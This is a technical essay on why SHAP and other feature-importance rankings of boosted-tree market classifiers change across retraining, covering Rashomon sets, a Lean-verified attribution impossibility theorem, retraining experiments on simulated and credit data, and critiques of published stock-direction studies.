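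The theorems describe what can happen across a class of models, but they don't give the failure rate for a particular boosted classifier. In a linear model with a known average for each feature, an analyst can read the direction of each effect from interventional values. Boosted trees are flexible enough for the theorems to be relevant, especially for features such as RSI, where a model may respond differently to mid-range values than to either extreme. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the question and then querying the model directly. To learn how a classifier responds to the 5-day return, an analyst can raise that return slightly on each day in the sample and record the change in output, but must first decide whether to raise the 10-day return as well.

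## Theory across retrained models: why rankings change order

Suppose an analyst retrains a direction classifier and finds that the 12-day return has replaced the 10-day return at the top of the importance chart. The new model is as accurate as the old one, and the analyst calculated both charts the same way. Each chart can be right about its own model, because two models can make almost the same predictions from different inputs.

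### The Rashomon set

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. As Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out, it means that statisticians cannot determine from the data which of these models generated it. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, define the Rashomon set as every model $f$ in a class whose loss satisfies

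$$L(f) \le (1+\epsilon)\,L(f^*),$$

where $f^*$ is the best model in the class and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance that the analyst chooses.

An example shows how different the members of this set can be. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the 10-day and 12-day returns, standardized, with correlation $r = 0.91$. Let the outcome be tomorrow's return, also standardized. Suppose the best linear forecast is $b(x_1+x_2)$ and explains 1% of the outcome's variance, so $b$ is about 0.051. A simpler "10-day model" forecasts $2bx_1$, and a simpler "12-day model" forecasts $2bx_2$.

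Moving all the weight to the 10-day return changes the forecast by $b(x_1-x_2)$, which is tiny on most days because the two returns nearly agree. The mean squared error rises by the variance of that change, $2b^2(1-r)$, or about 0.0005. The best model's error is 0.99, so the 10-day model's error is about 0.05% higher, and by symmetry so is the 12-day model's. In the 10-day model, the interventional importance is 0.08 for the 10-day return and 0 for the 12-day return, and these values are swapped in the 12-day model.

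These models would be almost impossible to tell apart using market data. The best model's advantage over the 10-day model would reach two standard errors only after about 35,000 trading days, or nearly 140 years. The 10-day and 12-day models have identical expected errors in this example, so no amount of data would separate them.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) proposes reporting the range of a feature's importance across all well-performing models, using a form of permutation importance. In the example above, shuffling the 10-day return raises the squared error by 0.005 in the best model, by 0.020 in the 10-day model and not at all in the 12-day model. The range therefore runs at least from 0 to 0.020, although the three models predict almost equally well.

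A separate range for each feature can still mislead. The ranges for both returns include zero because a good model can drop either one, but they don't show that it must then keep the other. Dong and Rudin therefore record each good model's reliance on all features together, in what they call a variable importance cloud. For highly correlated features, the cloud can show that one matters only when the other does not.

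The Rashomon set also changes with the sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) illustrates this with bootstrap samples, random draws with replacement from the same dataset. In one sample, good models' reliance on a particular feature ranged from −0.10 to 0.33, so some of them didn't rely on it. In another, the range was 0.33 to 0.36, so the feature seemed essential.

### Why the first split can matter

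A linear model can divide its weight evenly between two features, but a tree uses only one feature at each split. At the root of the first tree, the algorithm tries every feature and threshold and takes the split that reduces the error most. Splitting on the 10-day or the 12-day return reduces the error by nearly the same amount, so noise in the training rows can determine which one is chosen.

Suppose the tree splits on the 10-day return rather than the 12-day return. The model adds a fraction of the tree's output, typically a tenth, to the forecast and fits the next tree to the remaining errors. Those errors contain less of the signal that the two returns share, so both returns are less useful than before. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that the 10-day return nevertheless keeps a slight advantage over the 12-day return. Later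 trees tend to split on it again, and its lead grows over hundreds of trees. They call this first-mover bias.

Their worked example is less convincing than this account. It replaces trees with linear steps that each fit a single feature, and the outcome depends only on feature A, while feature B is correlated with A. After the first step, fitting A reduces the remaining error $1/r^2$ times as much as fitting B, or 1.23 times as much at $r = 0.9$. But the ratio was the same before the first step, because A was already the better feature.

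The result is different when the outcome is the average of A and B plus noise. With $r = 0.9$, each feature starts with a covariance of 0.95 with the outcome. If the first step uses A and corrects a tenth of the error, A's covariance with the remaining error falls to 0.855 and B's to 0.865, so the second step uses B. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that linear boosting alternates between the features in this case and does not concentrate credit on either.

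They attribute the concentration in real boosted models to properties of trees that the linear example leaves out. Threshold splits remove the signal less evenly than linear steps, which disrupts the alternation. In a deep tree, the feature at the root affects which features are useful further down. Many analysts also train each tree on only a random subset of the features, so one of the pair can be used more often by chance.

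To test the idea, Caraker and colleagues simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, the top feature's share of its group's credit rose steadily. The share stayed flat when they instead averaged credit across independently trained models with the same total number of trees. This flat share is only weak evidence about the cause, because averaging evens out arbitrary differences however they arise.

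The rising line fits the first-mover account, but sampling noise could also explain it. Early trees mostly fit what correlated features have in common, while later trees increasingly fit the small differences between them, which are mostly noise. Under either explanation, longer training can make the credit more unequal even though the features are equally informative. It is unclear how much of this is due to the first split.

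### The impossibility theorem

In May 2026, the same researchers published a theorem about what any ranking of correlated features can achieve. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) defines three desirable properties:

- A ranking is **faithful** to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first feature more credit.
- It is **stable** if it is the same for every model.
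- It is **complete** if it decides every pair of features, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, the first has higher importance in at least one model and the second has higher importance in at least one other. The paper calls this the Rashomon property. When it holds, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

To prove this, suppose a ranking that includes the 10-day and 12-day returns has all three properties. Because it is complete, it places one of them higher, say the 10-day return. Because it is stable, it keeps that order for every model, including one that gives more credit to the 12-day return. But to be faithful to that model, it must place the 12-day return higher, which is a contradiction. If it instead places the 12-day return higher, the same argument applies with the two returns exchanged.

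Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The core result assumes only the Rashomon property and needs no axioms about how models are built. The full formal version contains 305 theorems and lemmas, many of which rest on a set of 16 axioms. While writing it, the researchers found and fixed two logical inconsistencies in their original axioms. Lean guarantees that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but experiments are needed to test whether the axioms describe XGBoost.

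The core step is simple, since one fixed ranking cannot agree with two models that order the features differently. The researchers call the proof deliberately simple, and in an appendix they compare it with Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few reasonable conditions. They judge Arrow's result to be much deeper, because a voting rule can respond to how people vote, whereas a stable feature ranking must stay the same whatever the model.

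Models with the same expected loss can rank two features in opposite orders if exchanging the features would leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged. If a model gives two such features unequal credit, exchanging its two inputs produces another model with the same expected loss and the credits swapped. The 10-day and 12-day models above are such a pair.

If the training procedure also treats the two features alike, both orders are equally likely. Two independent retrainings then disagree half the time, and any fixed order is wrong for half of the models. With five interchangeable momentum features, each would come first in a fifth of retrainings.

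Rankings based on conditional Shapley values also reverse when the two inputs are exchanged. For a model that uses only the 10-day return, the importance is 0.49 for the 10-day return and 0.36 for the 12-day return. For a model that uses only the 12-day return, the two values swap. The gap between them is much narrower than with interventional values.

An analyst therefore has to give up one of the properties. A chart of a single model's Shapley values is faithful and complete but may change at the next retraining. A fixed order misdescribes some of the models. Reporting a tie gives up completeness, as does averaging credits across many models when the features are interchangeable.

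### Predicted and measured credit ratios

The theorem establishes that the order can reverse, but it gives no indication of how large the gap in credit will be. For gradient boosting, Caraker and colleagues predict the gap from two further assumptions. They first assume that a feature's credit is proportional to the number of splits that use it. They then assume how the splits divide between a pair of features with correlation $r$. Out of $T$ splits, the feature that the first tree chose gets

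$$\frac{T}{2-r^2}, \qquad \text{and the other gets} \qquad \frac{(1-r^2)\,T}{2-r^2}.$$

The reasoning behind these counts is that once the model knows the first feature, only a fraction $1-r^2$ of the second feature's variance is new. Dividing one count by the other gives the predicted credit ratio,

$$\frac{\text{credit of the first feature}}{\text{credit of the other}} = \frac{1}{1-r^2}.$$

The split counts are an axiom with an informal justification. Nobody has derived them from the boosting algorithm, and the experiments in the paper don't support them well. Caraker and colleagues trained XGBoost models of 100 trees on 2,000 simulated cases, with ten features in two groups of five, and counted the splits within each group. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and obtained the following ratios:

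| | $r=0.3$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.7$ | $r=0.9$ | $r=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, $1/(1-r^2)$ | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees of depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

At a correlation of 0.95, theory predicts a ratio of about 10.3, but trees of depth 6 gave 2.03. The formula also overstates how much the ratio grows with correlation. It predicts more than ninefold growth between correlations of 0.3 and 0.95, but the measured ratio for depth-6 trees grew by less than a quarter. Most of the inequality in those trees was already present at 0.3.

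The researchers correct the formula by replacing $r^2$ with $\alpha r^2$ and estimating $\alpha$ from the data, because a single split in the middle of a Gaussian feature captures only $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of its variance. For depth-1 trees, the estimate is 0.60, and the corrected formula gives a ratio of 2.18 at a correlation of 0.95, close to the measured 2.16. For depth-6 trees, the estimate is also 0.60, but the formula gives only 1.06 at a correlation of 0.3, where the measured ratio was 1.65.

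The assumption that a feature's credit is proportional to its number of splits is also rough. On a breast cancer dataset, the standard deviation of credit per split across features was 35% of the mean for depth-1 trees and 66% for depth-6 trees. Caraker and colleagues describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

### Overlapping windows

For returns over overlapping windows of $k$ and $m$ days, the squared correlation is $k/m$, so the predicted ratio simplifies to

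$$\frac{1}{1-k/m} = \frac{m}{m-k}.$$

The ratio is the length of the longer window divided by the number of days the two windows do not share. It equals 2 for 5-day and 10-day returns and 6 for 10-day and 12-day returns. The measurements suggest the true ratios would be less extreme. In the simulations, depth-6 trees gave 1.74 and 1.90 at similar correlations.

The formula also assumes that the features are interchangeable, which is only approximately true of such windows. The 12-day return includes two older days that the 10-day return leaves out, and those days may be less predictive. Suppose that tomorrow's return depends equally on each of the last ten daily returns and on nothing earlier, and that the 10-day return explains 1% of its variance. The correlation with tomorrow's return is then 0.100 for the 10-day return and 0.091 for the 12-day return. Given enough data, boosting would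 always choose the 10-day return first.

However, "enough data" means a long history. Even when one window is truly better, the other can have the higher correlation with the outcome in a realistic training set. In samples of 2,000 trading days, or about eight years, this would happen with the 12-day return about 18% of the time. With 8,000 days, it would still happen in about 3% of samples.

### Other types of model

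For the lasso, a linear regression that penalizes the absolute size of the weights, Caraker and colleagues give an infinite credit ratio at any positive correlation. They assume that it keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group and sets the other weights to zero. This is too strong. Suppose two standardized features have the same true weight $b$, and the lasso minimizes half the mean squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With unlimited data and a correlation below 1, it gives both features the weight

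$$b - \frac{\lambda}{1+r},$$

provided that this is positive. The lasso drops one of them when noise in the sample makes their estimated weights differ enough relative to the penalty. This happens easily when the correlation is high and the signal is weak, as in market data, and the ratio is then indeed infinite.

Random forests also consist of trees, but each tree trains on its own random sample of the rows, without using the errors of the other trees. The feature one tree splits on therefore does not affect which feature the next tree uses. If each tree chose between two features for its first split by a fair coin toss, a forest of 400 trees would typically split first on one feature about 210 times and on the other about 190 times, a ratio of 1.1. Caraker and colleagues predict that the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

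That prediction doesn't account for the fact that all the trees draw their rows from the same dataset. If the 10-day return happens to fit that dataset slightly better, most trees will favor it, and adding more trees won't change this. Choosing the candidate features for each split at random weakens the effect, because the 10-day return is then sometimes unavailable. A forest can still rank the two returns differently after training on new data.

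In neural networks, the random starting weights can decide which of two correlated inputs has more influence. The ratio depends on the architecture and the training process, and has no general formula. The theorem applies to networks whenever different starting weights lead to opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues tested neural networks but did not check their lasso and random forest ratios empirically.

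### Conditions for instability

Whether two features actually swap places depends on how the gap between them compares with the variation from one retraining to the next. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between their average importances over many retrainings, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of that difference across individual retrainings. If the differences are roughly Gaussian, the probability that a retrained model reverses the average order is

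$$p = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the flip rate counted per model. It is 50% when the average importances are equal, 16% when they differ by one standard deviation and 2% when they differ by two. The flip rate counted per pair of models, which is the chance that two retrained models disagree, is $2p(1-p)$. At a gap of one standard deviation, it is 27%.

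Correlation matters because it increases $\sigma$. In a linear model with noise variance $s^2$ and $n$ cases, the difference between the estimated weights of two standardized features has a variance of at least

$$\frac{2s^2}{n(1-r)}.$$

The standard deviation is therefore 3.4 times as large for the 10-day and 12-day returns as for two independent features. Independent features can also swap places if they are almost exactly equal in importance, but a modest gap settles their order. Highly correlated features need a much larger gap. Pairs are therefore most likely to change order when they are both highly correlated and similar in importance. If one feature is clearly more useful than the other, their order can stay the same after retraining even when they are highly correlated.

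For rankings to change order, retraining must also introduce some variation. Boosting is deterministic when every tree uses all the rows and features. Caraker and colleagues confirmed this by training 50 XGBoost models with different random seeds and no row or column sampling; all 50 rankings were identical. They state that XGBoost samples 80% of the rows by default, but the documented default is to use all of them. An analyst who keeps the default settings and changes only the seed will therefore get the same chart every time, but this is not evidence that the ranking is reliable.

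Row sampling, column sampling or new data can each make retrained models differ. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the seed, turned off XGBoost's own sampling and trained each model on a different 80% of the training rows, the rankings changed again.

Each step of a walk-forward test adds new data, but successive training sets share nearly all their rows, so the rankings of successive models are far from independent. The 10-day return might rank above the 12-day return for months, until a few new days of data reverse the order. An analyst could easily read the reversal as a change in how the market behaves, even if the relationship between past and future returns has stayed the same.

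## Retraining experiments on simulated and public data

When two features swap ranks between successive market models, the cause may be randomness in training, a few new rows of data or a real change in the market. Retraining experiments rule out a market change by keeping the data source the same. Researchers train the same type of model many times and compare how each one ranks the features by global importance.

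### Features from rolling windows

In the simulation closest to market inputs, Caraker and colleagues generated five autoregressive series, in which each value is a fraction of the previous one plus new noise, and computed 30 rolling-window features from them. They report training 50 XGBoost models and counting how often two features swapped order between models. Of the 30 reported pairs in which both features came from the same series, 8 (27%) swapped in more than 10% of comparisons. The least stable pair was a series and its five-step rolling mean, which had a correlation of 0.996 and swapped in 51% of comparisons.

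These flip rates are the share of model pairs that disagree on the order of two features, so they can slightly exceed 50%. If $M$ models split evenly, the rate is $M/(2(M-1))$, which is 51.0% for 50 models and 51.7% for 30. The highest rate reported for this simulation is 51.7%, so the true number of models was probably 30. The 10% threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because two features cross it when only two of 30 models rank them in the opposite order from the rest.

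The simulated series had a correlation of 0.996 with its five-step mean, which implies that each value kept about 99.7% of the previous one. The series therefore behaved like a price level. For independent daily returns, the correlation would be 0.45, so the 51% result is better evidence about prices and their moving averages than about returns.

In the simulation, pairs of features from the same series swapped ranks in 9% of comparisons on average, while pairs from different series swapped in 13% to 14%. These results don't show that overlapping windows make rankings less stable in general. The difference may arise because features that barely affect a model can easily swap ranks whether or not they are correlated.

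Another simulation by the same team separates the effect of correlation from that of similar importance. Two features with equal effects on the outcome swapped ranks in 48% to 52% of comparisons at every correlation tested, from 0.5 to 0.95, while two features with unequal effects never swapped, even at 0.95.

The team also imitated the repeated retraining of a walk-forward test. In each of 50 rounds, they added 5% more noise to a simulated dataset and retrained. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones, fell to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31, then recovered to 0.42 by round 50. A real walk-forward test adds new days but leaves the old data unchanged, so a market ranking need not drift this fast.

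### Number of trees

In the test of first-mover bias described earlier, which Caraker and colleagues repeated 50 times, the top feature's share of its group's credit rose as a single model gained trees. An even split would have given each of the five features 20%. The test measured shares of credit and had no flip-rate threshold.

To compare whole rankings, the researchers ran a second test with 5,000 simulated cases and 50 features in ten groups of five, again repeating it 50 times. At a within-group correlation of 0.9, the average rank correlation between repetitions was 0.958 for the best of 30 tuned models and 0.938 for a single model with about 15,000 trees. The researchers take this difference as strong evidence of first-mover bias.

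But the large model was also less stable when the features were uncorrelated, at 0.955 against 0.972, so most of its disadvantage does not come from correlated features. It also predicted less accurately. At a correlation of 0.9, its typical error was 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the tuned model. Noise alone would produce an error of 0.50, which no model could remove. Poor fit may explain some of the instability.

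The same team then crossed seven simulated datasets with seven training seeds to measure how much each contributed to the variance in feature importance. For the tuned model at a correlation of 0.9, the training seed accounted for 41% of this variance and the dataset for 38%, with the rest due to their interaction and noise. Rerunning training on one fixed dataset would therefore miss much of the variation.

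### Two credit datasets

A public dataset of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan includes each customer's bills for six consecutive months. The bills resemble lagged price levels because much of one month's balance often carries over to the next. Caraker and colleagues trained 25 XGBoost models on 10,000 of the accounts to predict who would default. Among the 23 features, 29 pairs had a correlation above 0.5, and the highest was 0.95.

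The average flip rate across the correlated pairs was 4%. The bills for the fifth and sixth months, which had a correlation of 0.946, flipped at a rate of 16%, or 4 of the 25 models if flips are counted per model. The low average implies that most correlated pairs kept their order in nearly every model, so the researchers' description of this dataset as a striking case of instability fits that one pair better than the average.

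In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) independently found a similar pattern in the same data. They split the categories into yes/no indicators, which gave 79 features, and trained 100 XGBoost models with identical settings but different random seeds. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. The most recent bill ranked third in 56 models, fourth in 39 and fifth in 5. Features in the middle of the ranking moved much more. An indicator for customers who used revolving credit in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

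On data from Lending Club, an American online lender, Caraker and colleagues found no instability at all. The dataset has 32,581 loans and 22 features, with three correlated pairs:

- the borrower's age and length of credit history (0.86)
- the loan amount and its share of the borrower's income (0.58)
- the interest rate and a record of past default (0.50)

None of these pairs swapped. Age, for example, had about three times the importance of credit history. For every pair, the difference in average importance was more than 36 times its standard error. With 25 models, as in the Taiwan test, the difference would be more than seven times the standard deviation between models, so a reversal would be extremely unlikely.

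The first pair is a demanding test because its correlation is about the same as that between 14-day and 19-day returns. The other two pairs are only moderately correlated. In a simulated lending dataset, the result also held at a correlation of 0.98, where income and credit score never swapped in 25 models. Credit score and years of employment had a lower correlation there, 0.92, but swapped in 12% of models. An analyst therefore can't identify unstable pairs from a correlation matrix alone.

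Market features may not be as stable as the Lending Club ones, because price direction is much harder to predict than defaults. Lin and Wang's models had an AUC of about 0.78, and a strong signal makes it easier to tell features' importance apart. When Caraker and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the values in simulated data, the number of within-group feature pairs with a flip rate above 10% across pairs of models rose from 12 of 20 to all 20.

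Unequal classes had a similar effect. Of 20 pairs, 7 crossed the threshold when positive and negative cases were equal in number, and 19 did when one class was three times as common as the other. Rises and falls are usually close to balanced, but the classes in a three-way label with a wide "flat" band are not.

### The survey of 77 datasets

To estimate how common instability is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard machine learning benchmark. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each, with 50 trees per model and random samples of 80% of the rows and features. They calculated importance on the same rows for all 20 models. They classed a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate over 10%, counted per model.

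By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, with a 95% interval from 56% to 77%. The rate rose steeply with the number of features:

| Number of features | Unstable datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 12 of 34 | 35% |
| 20 to 99 | 27 of 29 | 93% |
| 100 or more | 13 of 14 | 93% |

The 93% figure counts every dataset with at least one unstable pair of features, even if both rank near the bottom. It is therefore not the chance that the top of a market model's ranking is wrong, although many market models have 20 to 99 features. Larger tables also contain more pairs that could cross the threshold. A table of 28 features has 378 pairs, compared with 45 for a table of ten.

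The researchers regard 68% as a lower bound because 20 models are often too few to detect a borderline pair. A pair's measured flip rate exceeds 10% only if at least three of the 20 models differ from the majority. If the true flip rate is 10%, this happens only 32% of the time.

Stable pairs can also cross the threshold by chance. A pair with a true rate of 5% crosses it 7.5% of the time. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they were independent, the chance of at least one crossing would be 79%. The survey therefore misses unstable datasets and counts some stable ones as unstable, so it isn't clear that 68% is too low.

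The result also depends on the training settings. The researchers tried three configurations on eight of the datasets and found that four, five and six of the eight datasets were unstable, depending on the configuration. Shallow trees with a high learning rate gave the highest count.

### Measures of rank agreement

Flip rates describe one pair of features at a time. To compare whole rankings, most studies use Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ features whose ranks differ by $d_i$ between two models, it equals

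$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Rank correlation can be close to 1 even when the order within correlated groups is random. For example, if two rankings of 50 features place ten groups of five in the same order but order the features within each group at random, their expected rank correlation is 0.99. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.990 between random forests retrained on elite football data. That shows strong overall agreement but doesn't establish that closely related features kept their order.

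Lin and Wang measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which combines all the rankings in one number between 0 and 1. With $m$ models, the average rank correlation between pairs of them is $(mW-1)/(m-1)$. Their $W$ of 0.9775 therefore corresponds to an average of 0.977. Both measures can be high even when a single feature's rank varies widely, as it did here for one feature that moved between 15th and 61st place.

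Readers of an importance chart usually care most about the top few features. Jaccard similarity is a common way to compare the top-$k$ sets of two rankings. It divides the number of features in both sets by the number in either, so two top-five lists with four features in common score $4/6$, or 0.67. In the 50-feature simulation by Caraker and colleagues, with a within-group correlation of 0.9, the tuned model's rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.958, but their top-five sets had an average Jaccard similarity of only about 0.55.

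Which model looks more stable can depend on the measure. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, used 47 features to predict whether medical shipments would travel by air or by surface. They compared 20 retrainings of each of six types of model, giving 190 pairs per type. Logistic regression had the highest rank correlation, at 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for boosted trees and random forests. But the tree models had the most stable sets of top five features, with Jaccard similarities of 0.80 for boosting and 0.76 for forests. Their rank correlation was lower because many features had almost no importance, and the order of those features was mostly noise.

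These three independent studies support a milder conclusion than the most unstable pairs in Caraker and colleagues' work suggest. Retraining changes rankings, but the top features of boosted trees can be fairly stable on ordinary tabular data. None of the studies used rolling-window features, so they don't replicate the simulation that most resembles markets.

### Separating training from explanation

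A ranking can change even if the model does not, because many SHAP methods estimate Shapley values from random samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, first varied the training seed with the explainer fixed, then kept one trained model and varied which 100 background rows were used to fill in missing features. Each setting had five runs, giving ten pairs of explanations for every prediction. They tested trees, forests, boosting and neural networks on four public datasets.

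On the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, retraining usually changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did. The reverse was true on the two large ones, with about 45,000 rows each. A decade of daily prices has about 2,500 rows, which is between these sizes, while order-book datasets can be much larger than any of these. Hwang and colleagues could not control all of the explainer's internal randomness, so the variation they attribute to the explainer includes more than the effect of choosing different background rows.

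They also found that a common measure of stability can hide changes in rank. The $\ell_2$ distance between two explanations $\phi$ and $\phi'$ is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i-\phi_i')^2}.$$

Almost none of the observed distances exceeded the distance expected if a fixed amount of attribution were divided at random. Yet on the largest credit dataset, the set of top three features changed in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and how the background rows were sampled. For one neural network, even the top feature changed in 43% of comparisons.

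The two findings are compatible when features have similar credits. Suppose three features raise today's probability of a price rise by 0.011, 0.010 and 0.009, and a second run gives 0.009, 0.010 and 0.011. The $\ell_2$ distance between the runs is only 0.003, but the ranking has reversed. Market direction classifiers are especially prone to such reversals because their outputs usually stay near 0.5, which often leaves little credit to divide. Hwang and colleagues therefore also used top-three Jaccard distance and rank-biased overlap, which compares two rankings at every depth and gives more weight to the top.

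Their results concern single predictions, and much of the sampling noise should average out in global importance. TreeSHAP removes more of it because it is exact for a given background dataset. But retraining still matters. *The best way to select features?* (2020) points out that even deterministic TreeSHAP gives different rankings across validation folds because the forests differ.

Even with an exact explainer, an experiment can mix several sources of variation. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, each on its own train-test split. Of the 435 feature pairs, 162 had a flip rate above 10%. When all the models shared the same split, 102 did. The researchers attribute the difference to changes in which rows were explained, but the training rows had varied too.

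### Rankings of a deployed model

Retraining experiments measure how sensitive a ranking is to training choices and randomness. They can't establish which ranking describes the model a firm has deployed. If the 10-day return ranks above the 12-day return in 24 of 25 retrained models, but the deployed model splits mainly on the 12-day return, a chart that ranks the 12-day return first is still correct for the deployed model.

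Agreement between runs doesn't prove accuracy either. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background rows with a summary made by clustering the training data, which greatly reduced the variation between runs. But the summary also changed the game whose Shapley values they were calculating. On the largest credit dataset, 78% to 90% of the resulting explanations had a different top three features from the explanation based on all the training rows.

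Simulations with known causes test whether explanation methods recover an outcome's true drivers. *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, describes many runs in which these methods left one of the top three true drivers out of the top ten, even when features were only mildly dependent. The post treats this as a failure to show how the model works, but a low rank for a true driver may be accurate if the model relies on a correlated substitute.

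## Published market classifiers and their importance rankings

Researchers can check a feature ranking against the rule that generated the data in a simulation, but not in a real market, where the rule is unknown. Readers therefore have to judge from a study's design whether its importance chart supports its conclusions. In recent market studies, that often depends more on the label, the amount of data and whether the model has any predictive skill than on the Shapley calculation.

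### Explaining a price when the question is direction

Chen's benchmark covers 7,837 trading days of SPY, from February 1993 to March 2024. The models have five inputs: the opening and closing prices of the previous two days and today's opening price. SHAP ranks today's open and the latest lagged prices highest, but this ranking explains XGBoost's forecast of the closing price rather than the predicted direction.

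Suppose a model forecasts that today's close will equal today's open. Interventional Shapley values assign all the importance to the open and none to yesterday's close. Yet the predicted direction is up exactly when the open is at or above yesterday's close, so both prices matter equally for direction. The Shapley values don't reflect this because they explain the model's output, and the comparison with yesterday's close is made after that output is produced.

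An analyst could instead explain the forecast minus yesterday's close. In this example, the open would get a large Shapley value and yesterday's close a nearly equal one of opposite sign, as in the earlier example of price levels that cancel. If the analyst explains the up-or-down output directly, the Shapley values can depend on the price level. Suppose the output is 1 for a predicted rise and 0 otherwise, and the calculation draws missing prices from the whole price history. If the market opens slightly higher near its record high, the open gets +0.75 and yesterday's close gets −0.25. Near the historical low, the same overnight rise gives the open −0.25 and yesterday's close +0.75. A model that takes the overnight gap as a single input and forecasts the return avoids both problems.

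The gap also matters for the accuracy figures. With $O_t$ and $C_t$ for the opening and closing prices, the labeled move splits into two parts:

$$\ln\frac{C_t}{C_{t-1}} = \ln\frac{O_t}{C_{t-1}} + \ln\frac{C_t}{O_t}.$$

The first part, the overnight gap, is already known when the model makes its forecast. Suppose the two parts are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, and the gap accounts for a share $w$ of the total variance. The sign of the gap then matches the sign of the whole move with probability

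$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt{w}.$$

Logistic regression's 71.09% accuracy corresponds to $w = 0.38$. Chen doesn't report this share for SPY, but *Sequential Structure in Intraday Futures Data* (Mesfin, 2026) gives the figures needed to calculate it for Nasdaq 100 futures from late 2021 to 2025. The overnight gap has a standard deviation of 0.98% and the daily return 1.57%, so $w$ is 0.39 and the formula gives an accuracy of about 71%. The index is different and real returns aren't Gaussian, so the near-match is partly luck. Still, logistic regression could plausibly reach its score without predicting anything that happens after the open.

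Chen compares the models with three simple rules: repeat yesterday's direction, always predict a rise, or guess at random. The rules score between 49.94% and 52.57%, but none of them uses today's open. The obvious missing baseline is to predict a rise whenever the market opens above yesterday's close. Chen states that the forecast comes after the open, and concludes only that the inputs contain same-day directional information. The gap between yesterday's close and today's open could be enough to make that conclusion true. Labeling each day by whether it closed above its own open would show whether the models can predict the rest of the day.

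The gap may also explain why XGBoost's accuracy rises from 58.4% overall to 72.7% on the 154 days when it predicts a move of at least 1%. Those are probably days with large gaps, which the rest of the session is less likely to reverse. An illustrative backtest returned 239% before costs, against 35% for holding the fund, but it counted close-to-close moves, including the overnight part that a trader acting on the forecast would have missed. Chen warns against treating the backtest as a trading strategy.

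XGBoost may do worse than logistic regression because it predicts the closing price, and the direction has to be inferred from a small difference between large prices. It explains 98% of the variance in the closing price, but its root mean squared error is $4.68, or about 1.1% of the average price. Trees also tend to forecast poorly when prices rise above those in their training data. The reported precision and recall imply that XGBoost predicted a rise on only 35% of days, although the price rose on 53%. Since Chen trained logistic regression directly on direction, the comparison doesn't show that trees are worse at classifying direction.

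### A label that contains past returns

Rai and Soltanisehat (2025), in *A Multi-Model Machine Learning Framework for Daily Stock Price Prediction*, use a common method. They calculate 36 technical indicators for Apple, Tesla and NVIDIA, train nine types of model on 1,200 days and test them on the next 532. The best accuracy is 72.7% for Apple, 63.5% for NVIDIA and 63.2% for Tesla. For all three stocks, the top feature is the stochastic oscillator "fastK", which measures where the latest close lies between the recent low and high. Rai and Soltanisehat conclude that momentum indicators are the most influential and advise traders to prioritize them.

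Their label compares tomorrow's close with the average of the five previous closes. It is "up" or "down" if the difference exceeds a threshold and "neutral" otherwise. If today is day $t$ and daily returns are small, the difference is approximately

$$r_{t+1} + \tfrac15\left(4r_t + 3r_{t-1} + 2r_{t-2} + r_{t-3}\right).$$

Only $r_{t+1}$ is unknown. If daily returns are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the known part has a variance of $1.2\sigma^2$, 55% of the total. With no neutral class, predicting "up" whenever today's price is above its five-day average would be right 76% of the time, even if tomorrow's return were unpredictable.

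The neutral class makes the task harder. It contains about 32% of Tesla's days. If returns are Gaussian, the best guess from the known part alone would be right about 61% of the time with a band that wide, and XGBoost's 63.2% is only about one standard error higher. For Apple, a naive Bayes model classified every test day as neutral and scored 65.0%, which makes the best model's 72.7% less impressive.

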